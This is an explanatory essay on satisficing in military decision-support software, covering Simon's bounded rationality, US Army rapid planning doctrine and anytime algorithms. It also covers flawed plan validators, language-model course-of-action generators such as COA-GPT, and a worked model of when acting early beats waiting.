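# Satisficing in military decision systems: fast, imperfect recommendations under time pressure and with sparse data

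## What is satisficing, and where does it enter military planning?

Satisficing means choosing the first option that meets a set standard, instead of continuing to search for the best one, which is called optimising. The American social scientist Herbert Simon gave "satisficing" this sense in the 1950s, to describe how people and organisations choose when they have too little time, knowledge or computing power to examine every option. Military staffs work under those limits much of the time, and so does the software that now drafts plans for them.

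Suppose missiles crater an air base's runway while twelve of its fighters are in the air, each with about forty minutes of fuel. Five other airfields are within reach. There are $5^{12}$ ways to send the twelve aircraft to the five fields, about 244 million, and more than $10^{17}$ possible plans if the order of landing matters too. The best plan leaves the aircraft closest to their weapons and their next mission, but the staff can't use it if it takes half an hour to find. The pilots need a plan that lands every aircraft with fuel in reserve, on an intact runway with room to park, by a route clear of known air defences. Satisficing means sending the first plan that meets these requirements.

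### Simon's model of choice

Economic theory in Simon's day assumed that a decision-maker knows the alternatives, can rank every outcome and can calculate which alternative is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that people make these calculations, or could make them, in any complex situation. He proposed modeling a decision-maker with limited information and limited ability to compute. He wrote the first draft as a consultant to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, and continued the work under a contract with the Office of Naval Research.

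In Simon's model, the chooser considers only some of a set of alternatives, $A$. Each alternative $a$ could lead to any of a set of outcomes, $S_a$, and each outcome $s$ has a pay-off, $V(s)$. A classical optimiser picks the alternative with the highest expected pay-off, or the one whose worst outcome is least bad, and so must value every outcome of every alternative. Simon let the pay-off take just two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. Psychologists call the boundary between them the aspiration level. The chooser looks for a set of satisfactory outcomes, $S'$, and then for an alternative whose possible outcomes all fall inside it, so that $S_a \subseteq S'$. If alternatives come up one after another, the chooser takes the first that meets this condition.

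The same method works for goals that share no common scale. Each goal $i$ gets its own threshold, $k_i$, and an outcome $s$ is satisfactory if $V_i(s) \ge k_i$ for every goal. The staff with the twelve fighters can require ten minutes of reserve fuel and a certain length of runway without working out how many minutes of fuel a hundred metres of runway is worth. An optimiser has to set that trade-off, or something equivalent, before searching.

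The method can save a lot of effort. Simon tried it on two chess positions, each with roughly $10^{24}$ legal continuations over the next sixteen moves (eight a side). He looked for a clearly won position and then checked whether the opponent could escape it, so he had to examine fewer than 100 lines.

Accepting a good enough option can be reasonable, even though a better one may exist, when the options can't be compared all at once. In Simon's example, a man selling a house counts any price over 15,000 dollars as satisfactory. He would choose 25,000 dollars over 16,000 if he had both offers at the same time, but offers may come in sequence, and then he has to take or refuse each one before he sees the next.

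A subtler objection holds that satisficing is only optimising that takes account of the time and effort of search, with the threshold set where the likely gain from looking further just matches that effort. In Simon's version for the house, the best acceptance price on any given day equals the price the seller can expect if he refuses that day and goes on choosing well afterwards. The formula is correct but nearly useless to the seller, who would need to know virtually the whole probability distribution of future offers. Simon's realistic seller starts with a high price and adjusts it in light of the offers he receives. More generally, the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, though a persistent searcher may widen the set of options instead. A staff that cannot place its twelve aircraft may accept a smaller fuel reserve, or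 it may consider using a tanker or a straight stretch of motorway.

Simon used the word "satisfice" in the 1956 sequel to his 1955 paper, which does not contain the word. The sequel concluded that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not in general optimise. "Bounded rationality", now the usual name for the wider theory, first appeared in 1957, according to Competition Policy International, which reprinted the 1955 paper.

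### Courses of action, and the software that proposes them

In military planning, the alternatives are courses of action (COAs), which are candidate plans that specify which forces do what, when and where. A COA is viable if the available forces, fuel, weapons, sensors and time allow it. A viable COA may still fall below the standard. For example, it might be possible but very foolish to land all twelve fighters at the field nearest the enemy.

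Simon pointed out that a planner can still use the same kind of test for whether a plan is feasible and whether it is good enough. His example was a national mobilisation plan, which is feasible if it requires no more workers or steel than the country has. Finding the best feasible plan takes a separate calculation. But if the planner requires only that the pay-off exceed a given amount, that requirement becomes another inequality alongside those for labour and steel, and the search can stop at the first plan that satisfies them all.

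A decision support system is software that analyses information and offers assessments or options to a person who decides. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace such systems back to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. Developers have since moved from writing rules by hand towards training models on data. Militaries use these systems for quite different jobs. Some assess the situation by combining satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted messages and other data into one picture. Wood and colleagues give the example of MetaConstellation, a product of the US company Palantir, in which computer-vision models detect and track vehicles and structures while other models parse text for signs of hostile intent. Other systems generate and rank courses of action, and still others nominate targets.

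Satisficing suits some of these jobs better than others. Generating plans is a search through alternatives, so a program can stop at the first acceptable plan. It can also run as an anytime algorithm, which an operator can stop at any moment to get the best answer found so far. A ranked list of targets also has a cut-off, below which nobody looks. Satisficing fits poorly when the job is to work out whether a shape on a satellite image is a missile launcher or a lorry, because one of the two answers is true and the other can't be accepted as "good enough".

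Tolk and Kunde (2010), in *Decision Support Systems*, found a related mismatch in studies they summarised for the German armed forces. Mathematical planning tools help most with well-defined parts of a decision, such as choosing a route, but commanders most need help with whole operations, one-off decisions, and cases where they cannot estimate the odds of the outcomes. Tolk and Kunde adopted NATO's division of decisions into simple, automatable and complex. In a simple decision "to know is to decide", and a machine can in principle make it. An automatable decision would follow just as directly from the facts, but the facts are not yet known. Software can still track the decision points and the consequences of each alternative. Complex decisions stay with the commander, and software can only provide support. Rerouting the fighters is mostly an automatable decision, because if the staff knew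 which runways were intact, a calculation would settle nearly everything else.

### The US Army's two processes

Armies can satisfice without software, and the US Army has written something very like it into doctrine. Its full planning method is the military decision-making process (MDMP). Warrior Rising's *About the Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)* outlines seven steps, in which a staff analyses the mission, develops several courses of action (COAs), analyses and compares them, selects the best and produces the plan or order. The main disadvantage, according to The Lightning Press' *Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)*, a digest for serving soldiers, is that the process can take a great deal of time and effort, and the longer a higher headquarters spends planning, the less time its subordinates generally have to plan and prepare.

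Ike's *Bridging the Chasm* recounts that critics made the same complaint between 1997 and 2001, that the process produced decisions too slowly. Soldiers' experience early in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq then led the Army to make a series of revisions between 2005 and 2012. One result was the rapid decision-making and synchronization process (RDSP), which was already in the U.S. Army's interim manual *The Operations Process* (2006). The U.S. Army's *The Operations Process* (2012) includes it in the chapter on execution, the phase in which units carry out an order.

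The doctrinal text draws a contrast much like Simon's, without using the word "satisficing". In the version in The Lightning Press' *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)*, the MDMP "seeks the optimal solution", while the RDSP seeks "a timely and effective solution" within the commander's intent. In the RDSP, rapid analysis often matters more than detailed analysis, and leaders may do much of it in their heads. They also skip two parts of the MDMP, setting decision criteria and comparing COAs. Leaders who are satisficing do not need that comparison, though they would need it to find the optimal solution.

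The commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and intended end state, serves as an aspiration level. An option is good enough if it serves the intent. The fast process therefore uses a standard that somebody worked out beforehand, when there was more time. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a U.S. Army article on large-scale combat, describes a similar pattern. Division staffs use the MDMP as their primary planning process, and the cell that handles future operations refines the plan from day to day, with either standardised MDMP steps or the RDSP. The practice is not limited to the Army, since *MCDP 5*, the U.S. Marine Corps manual on the theory of planning, has a section on "Deliberate and Rapid Planning".

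In practice, the two processes overlap more than the doctrinal wording suggests. A conscientious staff that compares three COAs finds only the best of those three, which may be far from the best possible. Many staffs do less. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired major who has taught the MDMP, describes staffs that habitually produce one directed COA "with two throwaways". These staffs are in effect satisficing, and probably doing it badly, since nobody has said what standard the real plan had to meet. Brender thinks this shortcut wastes a chance to make plans better and planning faster. The U.S. Army reports in a handbook on the MDMP, based on evidence from its training centres, that commanders and staffs do better in exercises when they have trained hard in the process beforehand. That is an observation by trainers without a controlled comparison, and it concerns practice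 in the full method, though such practice may well make people better at the short one too.

The Army trusts the RDSP's shortcut to leaders who know the plan and can ask questions, and who may notice that a report looks wrong. A program has only its inputs, so the RDSP does not justify letting software take the same shortcut.

### Too little computing, or too little data

A recommendation for the twelve fighters can fall short for two quite different reasons, and everything that follows depends on keeping them apart.

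The program may have stopped computing early. It tried a few thousand assignments and returned one that passed, although it already had enough data to identify a better one. Another ten minutes of computing might have found it.

Alternatively, the data may not contain the answer. Suppose a missile also struck the fourth airfield a quarter of an hour ago and nobody has reported it. Every plan that sends aircraft there will pass the runway test, whether the program runs for ten seconds or ten hours. More computing time fixes only the first defect, but a call to the control tower or a drone over the airfield would help with this one.

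A little algebra makes the point exact. Let $a^*$ be the best option in the real situation, $a_D$ the option that an unlimited search would pick on the basis of the data $D$, and $a_t$ the option that the program returns after time $t$. If $V$ measures how well an option turns out in reality, the total loss splits in two:

$$V(a^*) - V(a_t) = [V(a^*) - V(a_D)] + [V(a_D) - V(a_t)]$$

The first bracket is the loss from poor data, which does not depend on $t$. The second is the loss from stopping early, which reaches zero when the search finishes but may not shrink steadily before then. It can even be negative. For example, a hasty plan that happens to avoid the fourth airfield beats the "optimal" plan that fills it with aircraft. Extra computing moves the recommendation towards the best option according to the data, which improves the real outcome only to the extent that the data are right.

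Simon recognised both limits. According to Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon*, rules of thumb save on both collecting information and thinking. His model, though, treated both as parts of a single task, learning which outcomes each alternative leads to, and his favourite illustration, chess, obscures the difference between them. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the RAND draft of the later paper, Simon (1953) described an attacker whose plan fails because he did not calculate far enough, or because he looked at only one part of the board. More thought would fix either mistake, because a chess player, unlike a commander, can see every piece.

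A study of these systems by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University describes several problems with the data. Combat data are limited, and deception and the availability of sensors skew them. Predictions based on physical laws also differ in kind from predictions about people, for which accurate models and direct observations are both lacking. CSET gives "What will the enemy do?" as an example of a question whose uncertainty no system can fully remove. For the diverted fighters, fuel consumption can be predicted from physical laws, but the target of the next salvo cannot.

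The two defects can also compound each other. A search that stops at the first acceptable plan finishes soonest when the data show few obstacles, which may mean that the area is safe or that nobody has looked for them. An operator who gets a plan within seconds cannot tell which from the plan alone.

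## How does a system produce a usable option before it has finished?

Planning software can answer early if it keeps a complete plan while it looks for a better one. In the earlier example of twelve fighters and five airfields, the program generates a candidate plan that assigns each aircraft to an airfield, then tests it against the hard constraints, which are requirements that no other merit can offset. Every aircraft must have the range to reach its field and the fuel to land with ten minutes in reserve, and no two may need the same runway at the same moment. A strike mission would add constraints on weapons. The program discards any candidate that breaks a hard constraint, or repairs it and tests it again.

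A candidate plan that passes gets a score, perhaps based on how close it leaves the aircraft to their weapons. If the score reaches the aspiration level, the search stops. Otherwise, the program keeps the better of this plan and the previous best, then generates another. When time runs out, it returns the plan it has kept.

The program needs a rule, set in advance, for what to do if time runs out before any candidate plan has passed. It can return nothing, or it can return the plan that came closest. That plan may still be useful if the operator can see which constraint it breaks. For example, eleven aircraft might land with a full fuel reserve and the twelfth with four minutes of fuel. Without a label showing this, the operator can't distinguish the plan from one that passed.

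### How long to go on computing

A program that can give a usable answer before it finishes is called an anytime algorithm, a term Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced in 1988. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways to control such algorithms when computing the optimal answer is infeasible or not worth the cost.

Other procedures, called contract algorithms, need to know the deadline before they start and may not produce a usable answer until then. One would work for the fighters if fuel were the only limit, but a second salvo could force the decision early. A staff with only a contract algorithm can run it for one minute, then two, then four and so on, keeping the answer from the last finished run. If the interruption comes after the first minute, that run will have taken more than a quarter of the elapsed time.

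To choose a stopping time, a designer needs the algorithm's performance profile, which is the expected quality of its answer as a function of time. Trial runs on many similar problems supply it. In a simple case, arithmetic is enough. Suppose each candidate takes 30 seconds to generate and test, and has a 20% chance of being adequate, whatever happened to the others. The first adequate plan then takes five candidates on average, or 2.5 minutes. Five minutes allow ten candidates, and the chance that at least one is adequate is

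$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

Ten minutes raise the chance to about 99%, so the second five minutes add fewer than ten percentage points, compared with 89 for the first five. Four processors working in parallel would cut the average wait to about 51 seconds if their candidates were independent, but forty small variations on one plan tend to fail together.

Whether the later minutes are worth having depends on what delay costs. Let $Q(t)$ be the expected value of the best plan in hand after time $t$, and $C(t)$ the cost of having waited that long, in the same units. Another step of length $\Delta t$ is worthwhile if

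$$Q(t+\Delta t) - Q(t) > C(t+\Delta t) - C(t)$$

In work published in 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each computation as an action whose value comes from the better choice it leads to. If the program already has a plan that beats every rival by a wide margin, computing more precise scores wastes time because it can't change which plan the pilots get. A program that estimates the value of computing only one step ahead can stop too soon, because a step that yields nothing by itself may prepare one that does.

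The profile is also an average over past problems, and the current run may be harder than most. If the 20% figure is well established, ten failures in a row are bad luck and the eleventh candidate still has a 20% chance. If it is based on only five earlier candidates, one of them adequate, the success rate is now one in fifteen, or about 7%. It may then make more sense to lower the aspiration level or look for a sixth airfield, much as Simon's house seller adjusts his price.

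### When the test passes bad plans

So far we have assumed the constraint test makes no mistakes. Now suppose it still passes every adequate plan but also passes one in ten inadequate ones. Each candidate then has a 28% chance of passing, which combines a 20% chance that it is adequate with an 8% chance that it is inadequate but passes.

| | Perfect test | Test that passes 10% of bad plans |
|---|---|---|
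| Average wait for a plan that passes | 2 min 30 s | 1 min 47 s |
| Chance of a plan that passes within 5 minutes | 89% | 96% |
| Chance of an adequate plan within 5 minutes | 89% | 69% |

The faulty test makes the system look better because plans arrive sooner and fewer searches end without one, but two in seven of the plans returned are bad. Doubling the machine's speed would raise the 69% only to 71%, the most it can reach however long the search runs. Halving the share of bad plans that the test accepts would raise it to 78%.

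Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same limit when language models wrote code. Each model kept trying until its code passed a small set of tests, and the researchers then ran that code through a much larger set. Weaker models' code more often passed the small set but failed the large one, so some weaker models could not match a single attempt by a stronger model even with unlimited tries. Likewise, if only 5% of the candidate plans for the fighters are adequate instead of 20%, about two-thirds of the plans that pass are bad.

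Stroebl and colleagues also applied a penalty for each wrong answer that passed, and found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computing was free. When the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded the reward for a right one, the best number for a weak model could be zero. They point out that the problems needing many attempts tend to be the hard ones, on which false passes are more common. A plan that passes after many rejections therefore deserves more suspicion than one that passes at once. Their evidence comes from short programming exercises, but the ceiling follows from the arithmetic and applies to any search that stops at the first pass.

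### A search for a battalion's positions

*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning search of this kind, built at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The search recommends where a mechanised battalion should place its platoons against an enemy force of sixteen platoons advancing across Rådmansö, near Norrtälje, Sweden. The map has fourteen areas, called boxes, where the two sides might fight. Sixteen distinct platoons could occupy them in $14^{16}$ ways, or about $2 \times 10^{18}$.

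The program starts with 256 placements that a statistical design spreads across the possibilities. It then makes new placements from the ones that have done well. In about 40% of cases it moves one platoon in a good placement, usually to a nearby box. In most of the rest it mixes two good placements, taking each platoon's position from one or the other. A simulation moves both sides along the roads and works out each battle from loss tables used at the US Army's school at Fort Leavenworth. If a platoon meets the enemy before reaching its box, the move is illegal, and the search gives the placement a severe score penalty instead of rejecting it outright.

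The score is

$$X = R + 0.2\,L_{\text{own}} - 0.1\,L_{\text{enemy}}$$

where $R$ is the enemy's remaining combat strength and the two $L$ terms are each side's losses. Lower is better, and in this scenario a score below zero means that the defenders have stopped the enemy. The program simulates twelve candidates at a time on twelve processor cores. It stops when seventeen rounds in a row have added nothing to its forty best placements. With ten platoons it examined about 4,500 placements out of some 289 billion, and took 456 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 85.

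The search ends when the score stops improving, whether or not the plan is good enough, so this stopping rule is not satisficing. A commander who only needs to stop the enemy could set the aspiration level at $X < 0$ and would often have an answer sooner. Schubert and colleagues measured how the best score improved round by round, over 100 runs with seven platoons and 100 with ten, which amounts to a performance profile. With ten platoons, the search found a winning placement quickly. With seven, the smallest number that could stop this enemy, few placements won and the early results varied much more from run to run. An operator who interrupts both searches after the same number of rounds may therefore have a winning plan for ten platoons but a losing one for seven.

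They conclude that the full analysis is fast enough for some scenarios. For others, they suggest that the program could present its results as they arrive, which would be easy to add because the search already improves its results step by step. They leave open how a commander would work with it.

The simulation is a bigger limitation than the search. It ignores terrain and weather, and gives all the defenders' units a speed of 30 kilometres an hour. The enemy platoons follow routes recorded in an earlier exercise, regardless of how the battle goes. In 456 seconds the system finds a good defence against that enemy, but a real enemy would presumably change its route if it found five platoons in the way.

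### Working out where the enemy is

The Swedish program receives the enemy's positions as an input. Software that has to work them out needs a somewhat different loop, because it can't settle for a hypothesis about what is there that is merely good enough. Photographs, radar, intercepted signals and informants each bear on many hypotheses at once, and the enemy is trying to deceive. Even if a staff could write down the whole decision problem in time, calculating the best policy would take an unreasonable amount of computing. Simple rules of thumb are fast enough, but relying on them alone can be catastrophic, for instance when a decoy has exactly the features a rule tests for.

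One workable design combines simple rules with a slower probabilistic calculation. The rules respond to incoming reports at once and pick out the hypotheses that matter, and the calculation then weighs the evidence for those. The calculation can use a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of many linked facts depend on one another. If the commander interrupts, the program should report the probabilities reached so far, such as 60% for a missile battery and 40% for a decoy. The rules still supply something to act on in an emergency, but the program shouldn't present the likelier hypothesis as established just because time ran out.

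### Plans written by language models

A language model instead writes a plan piece by piece, choosing each piece as a likely continuation of the text so far. If it answers directly, the time it takes depends mostly on the length of the plan and hardly at all on how many other plans were possible. It also accepts a mission described in ordinary prose, so nobody has to translate the problem into a formal model first.

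*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a system from the US Army's research laboratory that used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to produce several courses of action within seconds. The model received extracts from doctrine, a mission, a description of the terrain and a list of every unit with its position. Each course of action had a name, a short account of the strategy and one command per unit. A final plan took a few minutes, including time for a commander to ask for changes. A rival method based on trial and error needed 112,000 simulated battles of training for the same scenario.

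Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, against an opponent that mostly held fixed positions. On average the plans scored higher than those of earlier AI methods, and after two rounds of human feedback the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's mean score. Friendly casualties were higher than with the other methods. The researchers suggest that this may be because each unit got one order at the start and kept to it, while the expert and the other programs could react throughout. The improved score should not be credited to the model alone, since the human feedback specified which enemy units the aircraft should engage and how to divide the ground force.

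COA-GPT did little to test its plans before a person saw them. The prompt told the model to explain why each course of action was feasible within the limits of time, space and resources, but the simulation ran only after a human had approved the plan. A model can write "all units can reach their objectives in time" without calculating any distances, because such documents usually contain sentences like that. The sample plan in COA-GPT's prompt gives an aviation unit a command with an infantry unit's identification number. The sample is only a template, but a busy reader would probably miss the error, while a few lines of code would catch it.

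Checking a plan also takes much less computation than finding one. To test a finished plan for the twelve fighters, a program needs only a few dozen comparisons of fuel, distance, runway length and parking space. There is little reason to rely on a model's answer about whether the fuel is sufficient when simple arithmetic could check it almost instantly.

Language models have become much better at planning since COA-GPT, and the older claim that they cannot plan no longer holds. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new planning tasks, counting any valid plan as a solution. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-5 solved 205. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, eleven more than the best of three conventional planning programs.

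Nevertheless, a separate program had to check every plan, because a language model's plans are not guaranteed to be valid, and Gemini gave no valid plan on 115 tasks. It also trailed on the tasks that most resemble moving units. It solved 30 of 45 transport tasks, against 33 for the best conventional planner, and 16 exploration rover tasks, against 34. The benchmark left out numerical and temporal planning, which are needed to account for fuel and timing.

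The language models were also slow. The conventional planners typically needed seconds on a single processor core, and Corrêa and colleagues report that the language models used orders of magnitude more time and energy. Gemini sometimes wrote tens of thousands of words of intermediate reasoning before it answered. COA-GPT's speed was therefore relative to that of a human staff, or of a program that needs retraining for each battlefield. Once someone has stated a problem formally, a conventional solver may well find a first valid plan sooner than a language model.

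*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks and repairs its plans as it produces them. One language-model component proposes routes, another estimates each route's chance of success, losses and duration, and a third writes timed orders for every aircraft. A rule-based validator then checks the orders against limits on resources, timing and the logic of the actions. If a plan fails, the validator returns the violation and the planner repairs that part. In a two-dimensional simulator of air attacks on a defended target, these plans succeeded in 86% of runs, compared with 72% for plans that a single model wrote in one step. Average aircraft losses fell from 2.28 to 1.33. The researchers removed each of the three planning components in turn but did not report results with only the validator removed, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from checking the constraints.

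A plan can pass all of the validator's checks, such as whether the aircraft have enough missiles, and still fail once an enemy reacts to it. Huang and colleagues had a language model rank seven plans on paper. It ranked one plan fourth that human experts had ranked sixth, and that plan also came sixth in simulation, with severe losses. The choice of simulated enemy mattered even more, so a success rate holds only for the enemy it was measured against. In the easier scenario, plans by Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time against an opponent run by a general-purpose language model, but 48% of the time against one trained to predict the attackers' movements. The full system's plans succeeded in 61% of runs against that trained opponent.

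It is hard to know from outside how well any fielded system does on these points. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a design in which language models would interpret orders and wargames would compare plans. Park, Shim and Kim found few public evaluations of complete systems, because of military secrecy and commercial restrictions. The published tests are also narrow. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for language models in military decisions, points out that evaluations of systems such as COA-GPT rely mainly on tactical success. A plan can score well on those measures while breaking a legal constraint that the test doesn't include.

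## When is an early, imperfect option worth more than a later, better one?

An early option is worth more than a later, better one if waiting would lose more of the opportunity than it would gain in accuracy. Simple arithmetic shows that this is true only in some situations, though military writers have mostly argued for acting early. It depends mainly on how serious a mistake would be and what happens if nobody acts.

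### Deciding faster than the enemy

According to *Warfighting* (MCDP 1), the manual that sets out the U.S. Marine Corps' philosophy of war, no battlefield problem has a perfect solution, because commanders always decide under uncertainty and no two situations are alike. The manual advises a form of satisficing, in which commanders choose "a promising course of action with an acceptable degree of risk" and do so faster than the enemy. It quotes General George Patton's view that "a good plan violently executed now" is better than a perfect plan next week.

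The argument for hurrying owes much to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who lectured on conflict. He described a four-step cycle in which each side observes the situation, orients itself by estimating what is happening, decides, and acts. The action changes the situation, and the cycle restarts. In the Marine Corps' summary, the side that consistently completes the cycle faster gains an advantage that grows with every round, until the other side can't keep up with events. Marine doctrine adopted Boyd's ideas in 1989, according to the Marine Corps Association's *Cultivating Intuitive Decisionmaking*. The Marine Corps manual cites them from unpublished lecture notes. They are a theory of conflict and don't measure how much a faster cycle is worth.

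The Marine Corps also holds that any decision is generally better than none, and that delaying in an emergency because information is incomplete shows a lack of moral courage. But it counts a conscious postponement as a decision, and it warns officers not to rush when time isn't the limiting factor. A staff that chooses to wait ten minutes for a drone to look at an airfield is therefore not hesitating in the sense the Marine Corps criticizes.

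### What experienced commanders do

Some of the best evidence on how people decide under pressure comes from firefighters. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a US Army study, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 difficult incidents. The officers rarely felt that they had made a decision. They had compared options at fewer than 12% of the 156 points examined at which they could have chosen differently. In about four-fifths of cases, they recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew the usual response to it.

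Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, describes recognition-primed decision making. The commander sizes up the situation, thinks of the typical response, and imagines carrying it out. If it would work, he acts. If he finds a flaw, he tries to repair the plan, and if he can't, he considers the next most typical response. As in Simon's model, he looks for the first option that works, but experience helps him think of promising options early. Klein reports that officers on US Navy cruisers with the Aegis air-defence system mostly decided this way in real incidents, and compared options less than 5% of the time.

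The method also depends on noticing when a situation is unfamiliar. An officer once led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water did little, and the house was becoming very hot and oddly quiet. He ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed because the fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but the researchers thought he had noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water didn't fit together as they normally would.

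To test how good experts' first ideas are, Klein and colleagues gave four difficult chess positions to each of sixteen skilled players and recorded the first move each player mentioned. Grandmasters had judged only 20 of the 124 legal moves playable, but 41 of the players' 64 first moves were playable. That is about four times the rate expected by chance, though more than a third of the first moves were still bad. The firefighter study did not assess whether the officers' decisions were correct, so it shows that experts satisfice, but not that comparing options would have led to worse decisions.

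Klein suggests that recognition works best when time is short, conditions keep changing, goals are vague and the decision-maker is experienced. Comparing options makes more sense when someone must justify the choice, find the best option, or do a lot of computation. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, add that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. One of the fires, at an oil pumping station, took almost a week to contain and was outside the local officers' experience. They made many of their decisions slowly, in groups, and eventually brought in consultants. Relevant experience also matters when judging a program's first answer, and a fast answer is not evidence that the program has it.

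### Good enough under the widest error

A different argument for imperfect options applies even when nobody has relevant experience. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, recommend what they call robust satisficing. The chooser first decides what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that achieves it under the widest range of conditions. Let $\tilde u$ be the best estimate of the conditions, $u$ the true conditions and $k$ the aspiration level. The robustness of an option $a$ is the largest error it can absorb:

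$$\hat h(a) = \max\{h : V(a,u) \ge k \text{ for every } u \text{ within } h \text{ of } \tilde u\}$$

The twelve fighters have forty minutes of fuel and must land with ten in reserve, so no flight can take more than 30 minutes. Plan A leaves them closest to their weapons, and its longest flight should take 25 minutes. Plan B is less convenient, but its longest flight should take only 20. If flights take a fraction $h$ longer than estimated, plan A stays within the limit as long as $25(1+h) \le 30$, which allows flights to run 20% over their estimates. Plan B allows 50%. An optimiser who trusts the estimates picks A because it is more convenient, while a robust satisficer picks B because it tolerates larger errors.

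Simon held that people satisfice because their minds are limited, and that a chooser with unlimited capacity ought to maximise. Schwartz and colleagues argue that in some situations even an unlimited chooser should not maximise, because no amount of computing can supply probabilities that nobody can know. Without a relevant history, for example, any probability a planner assigns to an opponent's next move may be invented. Their rule is to seek an outcome that is good enough across many cases, which they distinguish from preparing for the worst case, since the worst case may be impossible to specify.

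Robust satisficing supports speed less than it may seem to. A staff has to test several plans against many possible errors, which takes longer than accepting the first plan that passes. But Schwartz and colleagues also point out that the leading options often differ by less than the uncertainty about any one of them, and ranking them precisely is then a waste of time. Speed also matters because the fighters burn fuel while the staff deliberates. After five minutes, plan A has no margin for error, and plan B's margin has fallen from 50% to 25%.

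Mogensen and Thorstad (2021), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether robust satisficing is plausible only because it implicitly relies on probabilities. Schwartz and colleagues deny this, since robustness measures how wrong an estimate can be without any claim about how likely the error is. That reply works for the two plans above, which differ on a single scale. But suppose plan B also sends more aircraft to the airfield nearest the enemy, so that B tolerates a stronger headwind but only A tolerates the loss of that airfield. The staff probably could not choose between the plans without some view of whether a strong headwind or a missile strike on the airfield is more likely.

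### A model of the trade-off

A small model shows how accuracy, delay and the cost of mistakes combine. Let $D(t)$ be the share of the opportunity left after $t$ minutes and $p(t)$ the chance that the option in hand is adequate. Let $G$ be the gain from acting on an adequate option and $L$ the error cost, the harm from acting on an inadequate one. If doing nothing is worth zero, acting at time $t$ is worth

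$$W(t) = D(t)\,[\,p(t)\,G - (1-p(t))\,L\,]$$

Suppose that $D = e^{-t/20}$, so the opportunity shrinks by about 5% a minute, and that $p = 0.95 - 0.25e^{-t/10}$, so the chance of being right starts at 70% and climbs towards 95%. The 95% ceiling might reflect uncertainty that the data can't resolve. With $G = 1$, the results for three error costs are as follows.

| Error cost $L$ | Best time to act | Chance of being right | Opportunity left | Value |
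|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 80% | 77% | 0.46 |
| 5 | 19 min | 91% | 39% | 0.18 |
| 20 | never | at most 95% | – | 0 |

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the value in the square brackets grows faster, in percentage terms, than the opportunity shrinks. For $L = 1$, that value starts at 0.4 and initially grows by 0.05 a minute, or 12.5%, compared with the 5% lost to delay. The two rates are equal after about five minutes. By twenty minutes, the option has a 92% chance of being right but is worth only 0.31, less than the 0.40 from acting immediately, so Patton is right in this case. But if the loss from a mistake is five times the gain from a correct choice, acting immediately is worth −0.8, and doing nothing is better than taking the available option for the first seven and a half minutes.

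The last row follows from a threshold. Acting beats doing nothing only if $pG - (1-p)L > 0$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

For $L = 20$ the threshold is 95.2%, just above the system's maximum of 95%. The threshold is more useful in practice than the best time, because a staff will rarely know the curves for $D$ and $p$ but can ask whether the odds of being right exceed the ratio of harm to gain. If a mistake would do five times as much harm as a success would do good, the odds should be better than five to one. The odds that a chess player's first move was good were 41 to 23, which is enough only when the harm from a mistake is less than about 1.8 times the gain from a success.

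The model has a flaw that matters for weapons. It multiplies the error cost by $D$, so the harm from a mistake fades along with the opportunity. That is reasonable when a staff moves a surveillance drone to another sector for the rest of the hour, since both the benefit and the harm last only as long as the hour does. A missile fired at the wrong truck does the same damage however late it is. If the error cost doesn't fade, acting is worth $D\,p\,G - (1-p)L$ and the threshold becomes

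$$p > \frac{L}{DG+L}$$

which *rises* as the opportunity slips away. With the same curves and $L = 5$, acting now never pays, at any time. A fleeting target therefore doesn't justify weaker evidence merely because it is fleeting.

### What it costs to do nothing

So far, doing nothing has been worth zero. If it costs $C$ instead, acting is better whenever $pG - (1-p)L > -C$, so the threshold falls to

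$$p > \frac{L-C}{G+L}$$

For example, a ship's crew must decide whether to fire an interceptor at an incoming missile. A successful interception scores 1, losing the ship scores −10 and wasting an interceptor scores −0.5. Doing nothing therefore scores −10, and a failed interception scores −10.5 because the ship is lost either way. Firing is better than doing nothing if the chance of success is above $0.5/11.5$, or about 4%. The crew should therefore fire on a recommendation with a one in twenty chance of working if nothing better will arrive in time. If doing nothing scored 0 and a failed interception still scored −10.5, the threshold would be 91%.

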